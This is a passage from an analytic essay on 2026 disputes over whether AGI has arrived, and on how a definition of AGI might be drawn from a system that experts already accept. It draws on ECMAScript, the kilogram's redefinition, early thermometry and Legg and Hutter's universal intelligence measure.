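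On November 22 Elon Musk, who has his own AI business, responded to the proof by declaring that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. He did not say which model he meant, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, found it strange that a superintelligence still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours. In replies included in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), one person pointed out that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, and another that driverless taxis were carrying paying customers.

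People had begun to argue about superintelligence before they agreed on whether AGI had arrived. Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg of Google DeepMind had raised his estimate of the chance that AGI would arrive by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent. He evidently did not think it was here yet, while someone else was already claiming that AI had passed it.

Evidence from ordinary work in the same month was less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap widened between June and October. This is compatible with the Riemann proof, because a computer can check a proof automatically, but much office work can't be checked that way. New models also don't always improve on the last in every way. In *AI #197*, Zvi judged that GPT-6.2 Astra, a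 later version, was more intelligent but in many ways less useful.

### Facts, meanings and values

Most of these disputes would have continued even if everybody had seen the same test results.

| Dispute | What both sides accepted | What they mainly disagreed about |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Cotra | OpenAI's definition | Facts: whether Opus 4.5 met it |
| Chen and colleagues, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Models do well on many benchmarks | Meaning: whether that kind of success is general intelligence. Also facts about reliability |
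| Worley and his readers | The models were very good at programming | Meaning: how many gaps an AGI may have. Also values: whether alarm does any good |
| ARC Prize and OpenAI | Both of Astra's scores | Meaning: how much of the software around a model to count as part of it |
| Huang and Marcus | Very little | Unclear, because Huang gave no definition |
| Musk and LeCun | Machines can do remarkable mathematics | Meaning: whether superintelligence requires physical skill |

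Disagreements about facts have sometimes ended quickly. Todd wrote in early 2026 that the best models could not finish a Pokémon game that children can finish. In July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only what was on the screen. But this did not settle the dispute about AGI, because Todd had listed several other weaknesses and most other people were arguing about definitions.

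### Ability, publicity and money

Most of the people who announced AGI did so soon after a new model came out. This fits the idea that dispute follows ability, but a release also brings publicity, so the timing alone doesn't show which one started the argument. To separate them, we need cases in which only one was present. Huang made his claim in March 2026 in answer to a podcaster's question, with no new model prompting it, so publicity can be enough to start a dispute.

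The September dispute also doesn't seem to have followed general ability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its broad index of intelligence, the same as the OpenAI model it replaced and five points fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If dispute followed general ability, we would expect Fable 5.1 to have caused at least as much. This evidence isn't conclusive. The firm replaced that version of its index with a harder one the next day, and Astra was much better at unfamiliar games, which gave anyone who follows Chollet a good reason to pay attention to it in particular. But the dispute was loudest about the model whose maker had announced an AGI era.

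Commercial interest explains some of the verdicts. Huang would probably have welcomed a successful new model trained on his chips in much the same words whether or not it was AGI. In tangerine's formula, V is then close to 1 for his post, so it should hardly change our minds. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* adds that Huang had told investors in August that AGI was a senseless milestone, since AI had already reached it for certain tasks.

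People who deny that AGI has arrived have interests too. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on criticising the industry's claims, and LeCun has founded a company to pursue a different kind of AI. Xataka's *Para Jensen Huang, "la AGI ha llegado" con GPT-6 Astra* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought AGI was still some years away. He would hardly want to concede that a competitor had built it first. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also thought AGI was far off, and his view is more informative because his company owns a large stake in OpenAI and would gain from excitement about its products. Commercial interest can't explain the whole dispute, since the academics who wrote in *Nature* and their critics disagreed too, and they weren't selling any AI.

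Investors' behaviour may also be evidence, because they have money at stake. Nvidia's share price fell 2 per cent on the first trading day after Huang's post. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things to be useful and that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a better sign. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10 per cent a year, real rates would be near 10 per cent, but they are far lower. He also cited a study of what happens to long-term US government bonds when companies release important new models. Their yields tend to drop, by just over 0.1 percentage points on average, as if investors were disappointed.

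This test still relies on opinion, though it weights people by how much they invest. It also measures expected growth, and investors could agree that a system was AGI but expect little growth from it because they thought governments would restrict its use.

### Whether sceptics have moved the goalposts

Forrester accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts for AGI towards superintelligence. This would be a version of the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a task a mark of intelligence once machines can do it. Chess is the best-known example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

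Hofstadter was right to drop the threshold he had stated in advance. Deep Blue could not hold a conversation or learn another game, so skill at chess had turned out to be a poor proxy for general intelligence. We can distinguish such a correction from the AI effect by asking whether the system that passed a test also has the abilities the test was meant to indicate. If it does, a critic who still drops the test has moved the goalposts.

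By this standard, ARC Prize has mostly behaved well. Before it launched ARC-AGI-3, it expected the number of moves a player needed to continue to separate people from machines. Astra disproved this, and ARC Prize said so. It is now considering benchmarks for open-ended innovation and for AI that improves itself. These are useful things to measure, but making them a condition for AGI would be moving the goalposts, because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and few people would do well on these benchmarks.

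Marcus's record is mixed. In 2023 he defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's, and he says he has kept to this definition. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up his ten tasks well before Astra appeared, so he did not invent them to exclude it. They agreed that doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. Some of the tasks are reasonable, such as laughing at the right moments in a film or mastering a new video game within hours. But three of them are to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, write Pulitzer-calibre books and make Nobel-calibre discoveries. To reach eight, a system that did the other seven would still need at least one of these achievements, which are beyond almost everyone.

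Another of the ten tasks is to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Converting one proof wouldn't show that a system can do this for any proof. If a system eventually can, Marcus may still not count it.

Solving the Riemann hypothesis was a threshold that people had named in advance. In Zvi's account, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says that for three decades a solution was the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters did not expect one until 2035. Yudkowsky was talking about danger, and a system could be dangerous without being AGI. Still, anyone who treated a solution as a sign of AGI before November 2026 now has to accept that the sign has appeared or explain why it was a poor one.

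People who say AGI has arrived have also dropped thresholds, so we can't tell whether the goalposts have moved by looking only at the sceptics. Huang used building a billion-dollar company as a threshold in March but left it out in September, when no AI had yet built one. Brockman did not try to show that Astra outperformed people at most economically valuable work, although his company's charter defines AGI that way.

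### How to measure the dispute

Nobody appears to run a regular survey that asks experts whether AGI exists. Surveys usually ask about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asks its panel to predict a majority verdict. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Halperin helped to run another survey, of groups ranging from the general public to AI researchers, and most expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. Someone could give either of these answers whether or not they believe AGI exists.

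Many people would not understand the question. Todd reports that only about 70 per cent of people at the largest AI conference, and about 10 per cent of the public, seemed to know what "AGI" stands for. A poll of 1,000 members of the public would include about 100 who knew the term, with a margin of error for that group of about ten percentage points either way. To reduce it to three points, pollsters would need to question more than 10,000 people. The other 90 per cent might still answer, but their answers would mostly show how they felt about AI.

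A survey of experts would be more useful if it asked the same people every year about particular systems, including old ones. Half of the experts, chosen at random, could receive a definition of AGI, and the other half could use their own. Here is what two rounds might look like, with invented figures.

| Question | Yes in 2027 | Yes in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Is System A, the best system of 2027, AGI? | 20% | 8% |
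| Is System B, the best system of 2029, AGI? | – | 40% |
| Does the best system available meet the definition in OpenAI's charter? | 5% | 30% |

Newspapers would report that belief in AGI had doubled, from 20 to 40 per cent, but the share of experts who call System A AGI has fallen from 20 to 8 per cent. System A is the same as before, so the experts' judgement must have changed. They may have raised their standards, as the AI effect predicts, or found faults in System A that they had missed. Asking them why they changed their answer would help to distinguish these explanations.

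The chance that two randomly chosen experts disagree about the newest system rises from 32 per cent in 2027 to 48 per cent in 2029. When everyone uses the charter's definition, the 2027 figure falls to about 10 per cent, which means that most of that disagreement was about the meaning of the word. The 2029 figure falls only to 42 per cent, so by then the experts would mainly be disagreeing about what System B can do or how to apply the charter to it.

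The survey would have to be fairly large. With 300 different experts in each round, a rise from 20 to 25 per cent could easily be due to chance, though surveying the same people each time would reduce the noise. It should also record whether each expert has used the system and whether they would profit from a "yes" or a "no".

Experts who answer "no" should name the easiest ordinary task that the system fails. If their examples change from running a vending machine to writing an Oscar-winning film, machines have come much closer to AGI, even if the percentage saying "no" has stayed the same.

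## How a definition could be drawn from a system already accepted as AGI

Repeated surveys of this kind might one day show that almost every expert accepts the same system as AGI. Researchers would then have an agreed example, which they lack today, and could study it to write a definition. The definition would not be circular, because it would describe what the system can do without referring to who had accepted it.

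### A specification written after the program

Programmers sometimes work in this order, treating a working program as the reference implementation until someone writes down its rules. Brendan Eich created the first version of JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, at Netscape in ten days in May 1995. Microsoft wanted its browser to run the same pages as Netscape's, but there was no full specification, so its engineers had to work out many of the rules from what Netscape's program did. A committee at the standards body Ecma began writing the rules down in November 1996, and Ecma published them as ECMAScript in June 1997.

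The committee mostly described what the existing browsers did, including their mistakes. For example, JavaScript's command for reporting a value's type returns "object" for "null", which stands for the absence of an object. In their history of the language, Allen Wirfs-Brock and Eich trace this to the way the first version stored values. The standard still requires this answer because correcting it would break existing web pages. A definition drawn from the first accepted AGI could likewise preserve that system's accidental features.

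The specification began as a description of existing programs. Today, if a browser departs from it, the browser's developers treat that as a bug, regardless of what Netscape's original program did.

Defining AGI this way would be harder in one respect than standardizing ECMAScript. The ECMAScript standard was meant to make every browser behave identically, but nobody would require every AGI to behave like the first one. A definition of AGI therefore has to pick out which of the first system's features matter.

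### From a verdict to a definition

The procedure for AGI would have seven steps:

1. Agree on a system, after a trial long enough for critics to find its faults.
2. Freeze it, by saving the exact version and fixing the tools and computing budget it may use.
3. Measure it and a range of rejected systems on the same tasks.
4. Find the measurements that separate it from all the rejected systems.
5. State a definition in terms of those measurements, with a threshold.
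6. Test the definition on new systems, and compare the results with the verdicts of judges who have not seen them.
7. If the definition does well, let it overrule early verdicts that conflict with it.

Freezing the system matters because the same model name can refer to systems that perform differently. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its reasoning. A system that learns continually also changes while people are studying it, so testers would have to restore the saved version before each test and let it learn only during the test.

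The most useful rejected systems are the near misses, because almost any measure separates an AGI from a chess program. For example, one measure might count how many of 100 occupations a system can do as well as a skilled worker, and another might count how many of 100 unfamiliar tasks it can learn in a day.

| System | Verdict | Occupations | Tasks learned in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Rejected | 0 | 0 |
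| Office assistant | Rejected | 30 | 10 |
| All-round system | Accepted | 97 | 95 |
| System trained on recorded work | New | 85 | 5 |

Suppose one team defines AGI as a score of at least 60 for occupations, and another defines it as at least 60 for learning. Both definitions classify the first three systems correctly, but the new system is AGI only under the first. The old verdicts therefore can't settle which team is right. They can't settle the threshold either. If the first team had chosen 90 instead of 60, it would have classified the old systems the same way but rejected the new one.

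Many irrelevant features would also separate the accepted system from the others. Suppose there are ten rejected systems, and each system independently has an even chance of having any given irrelevant feature. The chance that the accepted system has a particular feature and all ten others lack it is 1 in 2,048. Researchers who checked 10,000 such features would expect about five to separate the systems by luck. With ten more rejected systems, they would expect almost none. Real systems share designers, training data and methods, so their features are not independent, and researchers would need more systems than this calculation suggests.

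### Fixing a word by a sample

The philosophers Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (lectures from 1970), and Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), explained how a sample can give a word its meaning before anyone can define it. People used the word "gold" for thousands of years without knowing that gold atoms have 79 protons. According to Kripke and Putnam, the word applied all that time to whatever had the same underlying nature as the samples people called gold. Somebody in 1500 who called iron pyrites gold was therefore wrong, even if every neighbour agreed.

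If "AGI" worked like "gold", people could fix its meaning by pointing at an accepted system and discover later what made it AGI. This would also justify the last step of the procedure. We could believe chemists who said that a few of the things our ancestors called gold were something else, but if they said that about nearly all of them, we would suspect that they were using "gold" to mean something different. Similarly, we could use a definition of AGI to reject some early verdicts but not most of them. If only one system had been accepted, rejecting it would leave the definition with no example to support it.

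The difficulty is that a sample belongs to many kinds at once. A gold ring is also a piece of metal, a yellow thing and a piece of jewellery, so pointing at it and saying "the same kind of thing as this" does not determine which kind we mean. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because we have to know whether we are pointing at the ring as gold or as jewellery. An accepted AGI might be a neural network, a product of a certain company, a fast learner and a good accountant. The two teams in the example face this problem, since one treats the all-round system as a sample of competence at work and the other treats it as a sample of quick learning.

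Chemists found a hidden structure in gold that explains its colour, weight and resistance to rust, but AGI may have no such structure. If engineers built a second system with the same abilities but a completely different design, most people would call it AGI too, just as they call both pendulum and quartz devices clocks. The definition would then depend on what a system can do, and researchers would still have to decide which abilities to compare.

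A sample can also turn out to contain two kinds. Putnam mentioned jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike but differ chemically. If the first few accepted systems had little in common apart from their impressive results, researchers might need two definitions.

### A metal cylinder and the Planck constant

In 1889 an international conference made a platinum–iridium cylinder, kept near Paris, the standard of mass. Its mass was one kilogram by definition, so that value could not be wrong. About a century later, scientists compared the cylinder with its official copies and found that most of the copies had gained roughly 50 micrograms relative to it. They could not tell whether the copies had become heavier or the cylinder lighter.

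Since May 20, 2019, scientists have instead defined the kilogram by fixing the Planck constant, which relates the energy of light to its frequency, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A joule-second is a kilogram times a square metre per second. Physicists had already defined the metre and the second by other constants, so this number determines the kilogram. A laboratory can apply the definition with a Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force. Before the change, scientists had measured the Planck constant very accurately using the old kilogram, so they could choose a value that kept the unit almost exactly the same size. They now have to measure the cylinder's mass, which used to be exactly one kilogram by definition.

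The kilogram's redefinition is an attractive model for AGI because a definition replaced a reference object and could then correct it. An accepted AGI could fix a threshold in a similar way only if there were already a scale to put it on. The cylinder had fixed only the size of a unit. People could already compare two masses on a balance, and physicists had a theory that connected mass with the Planck constant.

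### Thermometers without a theory of heat

The first people to make thermometers had no such scale. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes how people began by judging heat by touch. They came to trust early instruments, which showed only that air or a liquid had expanded, because the instruments mostly agreed with touch. Later they used the instruments to correct touch. If you keep one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives a single reading, and we believe that instead. Chang calls this process of using an imperfect standard to build a better one, then using the better one to correct the first, epistemic iteration.

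Thermometer makers faced the same problem as the two teams. Mercury and alcohol thermometers agree well enough for everyday use. But if a maker marks both at the freezing and boiling points of water and divides the space between the marks into equal degrees, their readings differ by several degrees in the middle of the scale. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, the maker would already need an accurate thermometer.

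In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided this problem by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, but air thermometers filled at different pressures agreed closely. Regnault therefore preferred air thermometers, without assuming any theory of heat.

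Researchers could treat the two measures of AGI in the same way, by making five versions of the occupations test, each with different occupations, and five versions of the learning test, each with different tasks. If the occupations tests gave conflicting results for the same system while the learning tests agreed, researchers would have a reason to prefer the learning measure, and that reason would not depend on anyone's opinion about AGI. But if both sets were consistent, the tests would be reliably measuring two different things, and people would still have to decide which of them "AGI" should mean.

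### Whether intelligence has an underlying quantity

Temperature turned out to be a single quantity, and physicists eventually defined it without reference to any particular liquid or gas. It is unclear whether intelligence is like this. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts AI benchmarks with rulers and scales, because benchmarks measure abstract ideas that have no definite metric. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more hopeful. It hypothesizes that AI systems have stable hidden attributes, and proposes treating a measurement model's success as evidence that the attribute it describes is real. Temperature fits this account, since nobody knew at the beginning that the readings of different thermometers would converge.

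AI systems that do well on one benchmark often do well on others, which is some evidence that the benchmarks measure a common quantity. But newer models tend to have more training of every kind, which could improve many separate abilities at once. Similarly, expensive cars are usually both faster and more comfortable than cheap ones, though speed and comfort are different things. On the test based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. If such gaps persist, a definition drawn from an accepted system would have to be a list of minimum scores rather than a point on one scale.

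### Legg and Hutter's measure

The most ambitious attempt to define a single quantity comes from Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of a system π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

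- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It receives the system's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the system can expect to earn in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
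- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The chess computer Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue would fail in nearly every other environment. Legg and Hutter conclude that even a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would score higher than Deep Blue.

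Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and suggest that a practical test could estimate the score from a sample of environments. They do not know how well a person would do, and speculate that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because our brains are specialised for information from human senses.

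Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the score depends almost entirely on the rest. A system could therefore be very good at most complicated problems and barely raise its score.

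### A threshold, but not a machine

If people accepted Legg and Hutter's measure, a reference system would supply the threshold that the measure lacks. They could run the accepted system and a new one in the same sample of environments and call the new one AGI if it scored at least as high.

But first they would have to choose a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program. K depends on this choice, because a description that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Changing the machine changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two, but each bit of that change doubles or halves a weight. A simple case has only two environments and two systems, one that learns and one that does nothing.

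| Environment | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | Reward for the learner | Reward for the idle system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards learning | 1/8 | 1/1,024 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rewards doing nothing | 1/1,024 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The learner scores about 0.113 and the idle system about 0.013 on machine 1, and the scores are reversed on machine 2. A seven-bit translator is enough to allow this reversal, and translators between real programming languages are far longer.

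Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could change how systems ranked, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, for any behaviour a computer can produce, including doing nothing, there is a universal machine on which that behaviour scores as close to the maximum as you like. The machine they construct gives a large weight to an environment in which any departure from the chosen behaviour leads to zero reward forever.

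Their method also shows why a reference system can't solve the problem. Suppose a new system would answer some series of questions in a way that none of the old systems would. We can choose a machine that gives large weight to an environment in which only those answers earn a reward. The old systems all earn nothing there, so their order stays the same, but the new system moves above them. If the environment instead rewards every answer except those, the new system falls to the bottom. Both machines are consistent with every verdict people have already given, but they place the new system at opposite ends of the ranking.

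Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their machines are unnatural, but report that nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify a natural one to use instead. One proposal is to allow only machines that a short program can translate to and from some standard machine, but somebody still has to choose the standard machine.

The reference machine can also be an AI system. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses small language models, each frozen at a particular version. His puzzles involve continuing a sequence, such as a list of Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. He measures a puzzle's difficulty by the fewest bits needed for a hint that enables the reference model to continue the sequence. A hint takes more bits if the model assigns its wording a lower probability. He then adds a smaller amount for the length of the model's working. Twelve other language models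 did worse as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. His ability estimates also had a correlation of 0.76 with an existing index based on other benchmarks, for the ten models that appear in both, which is modest evidence that the two methods measure something in common.

But the numbers depend on the reference model. According to Hernández-Orallo's fitted curves, GPT-5.6 Sol solves two-thirds of puzzles at a difficulty of 129 bits with Qwen3-14B as the reference, and at 194 bits with the smaller Qwen3-8B. At the same success rate, Sol is ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with either of those references but slightly behind both with a third, Phi-4. Part of the difference may come from the puzzles, since each reference model could certify only 32 to 51 of them, and not always the same ones.

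People could use the first accepted AGI as the reference machine as well as the threshold. That would settle the choice of machine, but only by convention. Anything that system could describe briefly would then count as simple for every later system, and its peculiarities would become part of the scale, much as the mistake about "null" became part of ECMAScript.

### What "The Relativity of AGI" proves

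Choosing a universal machine amounts to deciding how much each task counts. In the January preprint *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that every definition of AGI depends on a decision like this. He treats AGI as a relation between a system and four things: a family of tasks, the probability that each task comes up, a measure of success, and a budget of resources such as computing time and outside tools. Without all four, he thinks the claim that a system is AGI is undefined rather than false.

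His first theorem is that the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks but not under another. To prove it, he takes one task that the system does well and one that it does badly, and puts each in a distribution of its own. This shows that the choice of tasks can matter. But nobody would test generality with a single task, and the theorem leaves open whether something like the all-round system could ever count as AGI under one broad set of tasks and not under another.

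A second theorem concerns small changes in the distribution of tasks. Majumdar's proof requires a change larger than the share of tasks the system may fail, although he says that an arbitrarily small change can make a system fail. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks, and a system fails on 1 per cent. If we move 1 per cent of the probability to a task it can't do, it fails on about 2 per cent and still passes. We would have to move just over 4 per cent to make it fail the test. The proof of another theorem, that no system can be robust against every kind of disturbance, has a similar weakness, because it works only if the definition allows no failures.

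Majumdar also argues that no program could correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI by inspecting its code. Even if he is right, people can test a particular system on a random sample of tasks and state the margin of error.

The procedure can meet Majumdar's main demand, because researchers would publish the tasks and the budget along with the frozen system. But they would have to choose the tasks themselves, because a system that everyone accepts as AGI presumably does well on many different sets of tasks, and its success gives no reason to pick one set over another.

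### Whether people are already the reference implementation

A critic might say there is no need to wait for a machine that is accepted as AGI, because there are already more than eight billion humans to compare machines with.

Majumdar replies that "human" is not a fixed standard, because people differ in culture, education and access to tools. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls the human standard intuitive but centred on our own species and hard to quantify. He still adopts a version of it, counting a system as AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist, which is a much higher bar than matching an ordinary adult.

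Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to make the standard precise by rating each question according to the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. On a base-10 scale, a question is at level 1 if one person in ten can answer it and at level 2 if one in a hundred can. They argue that measuring people against a standard taken from people isn't circular, because we could make the average human foot our unit of length and then use it to measure both feet and other objects.

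Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate how everyone would do from the results of a smaller group. They checked the method on groups whose full results they knew. The estimates were wrong by three or four percentage points on average for a set of reasoning questions, and by 12 to 16 points for an international test of school mathematics and science. On the international test, the small groups' results correlated more strongly with the full results (about 0.83) than the models' estimates did (0.5 to 0.7), so using the models seems to have made the estimates worse.

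They also found that different abilities need different scales. One step up their existing scale for the volume of material in a question divided the share of people who succeed by about 32, while one step up the scale for knowledge divided it by only about 5. They could correct for this by changing the base of each scale. But a common standard doesn't show that the abilities are one quantity, just as measuring height and wealth in percentiles doesn't make them the same thing.

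The critic is right that the procedure could begin now. Researchers could treat people as the accepted cases and today's AI systems as the rejected ones, then look for measurements that separate them. Since a person can't be saved unchanged like a program, they could keep the results of a large sample of people tested in a particular year.

People differ from today's machines in too many ways for the comparison to show what general intelligence requires. People have bodies, childhoods and a need for sleep, and they learn from few examples, remember last week and can usually tell when they are confused. Studying more people would not help, because nearly all of them have these features together. A machine accepted as AGI would help because it would probably lack some of them. If it had never had a body or a childhood, researchers could rule out both as requirements. If it learned from few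 examples and remembered last week, and every rejected machine lacked at least one of these abilities, both would be much stronger candidates for the definition.
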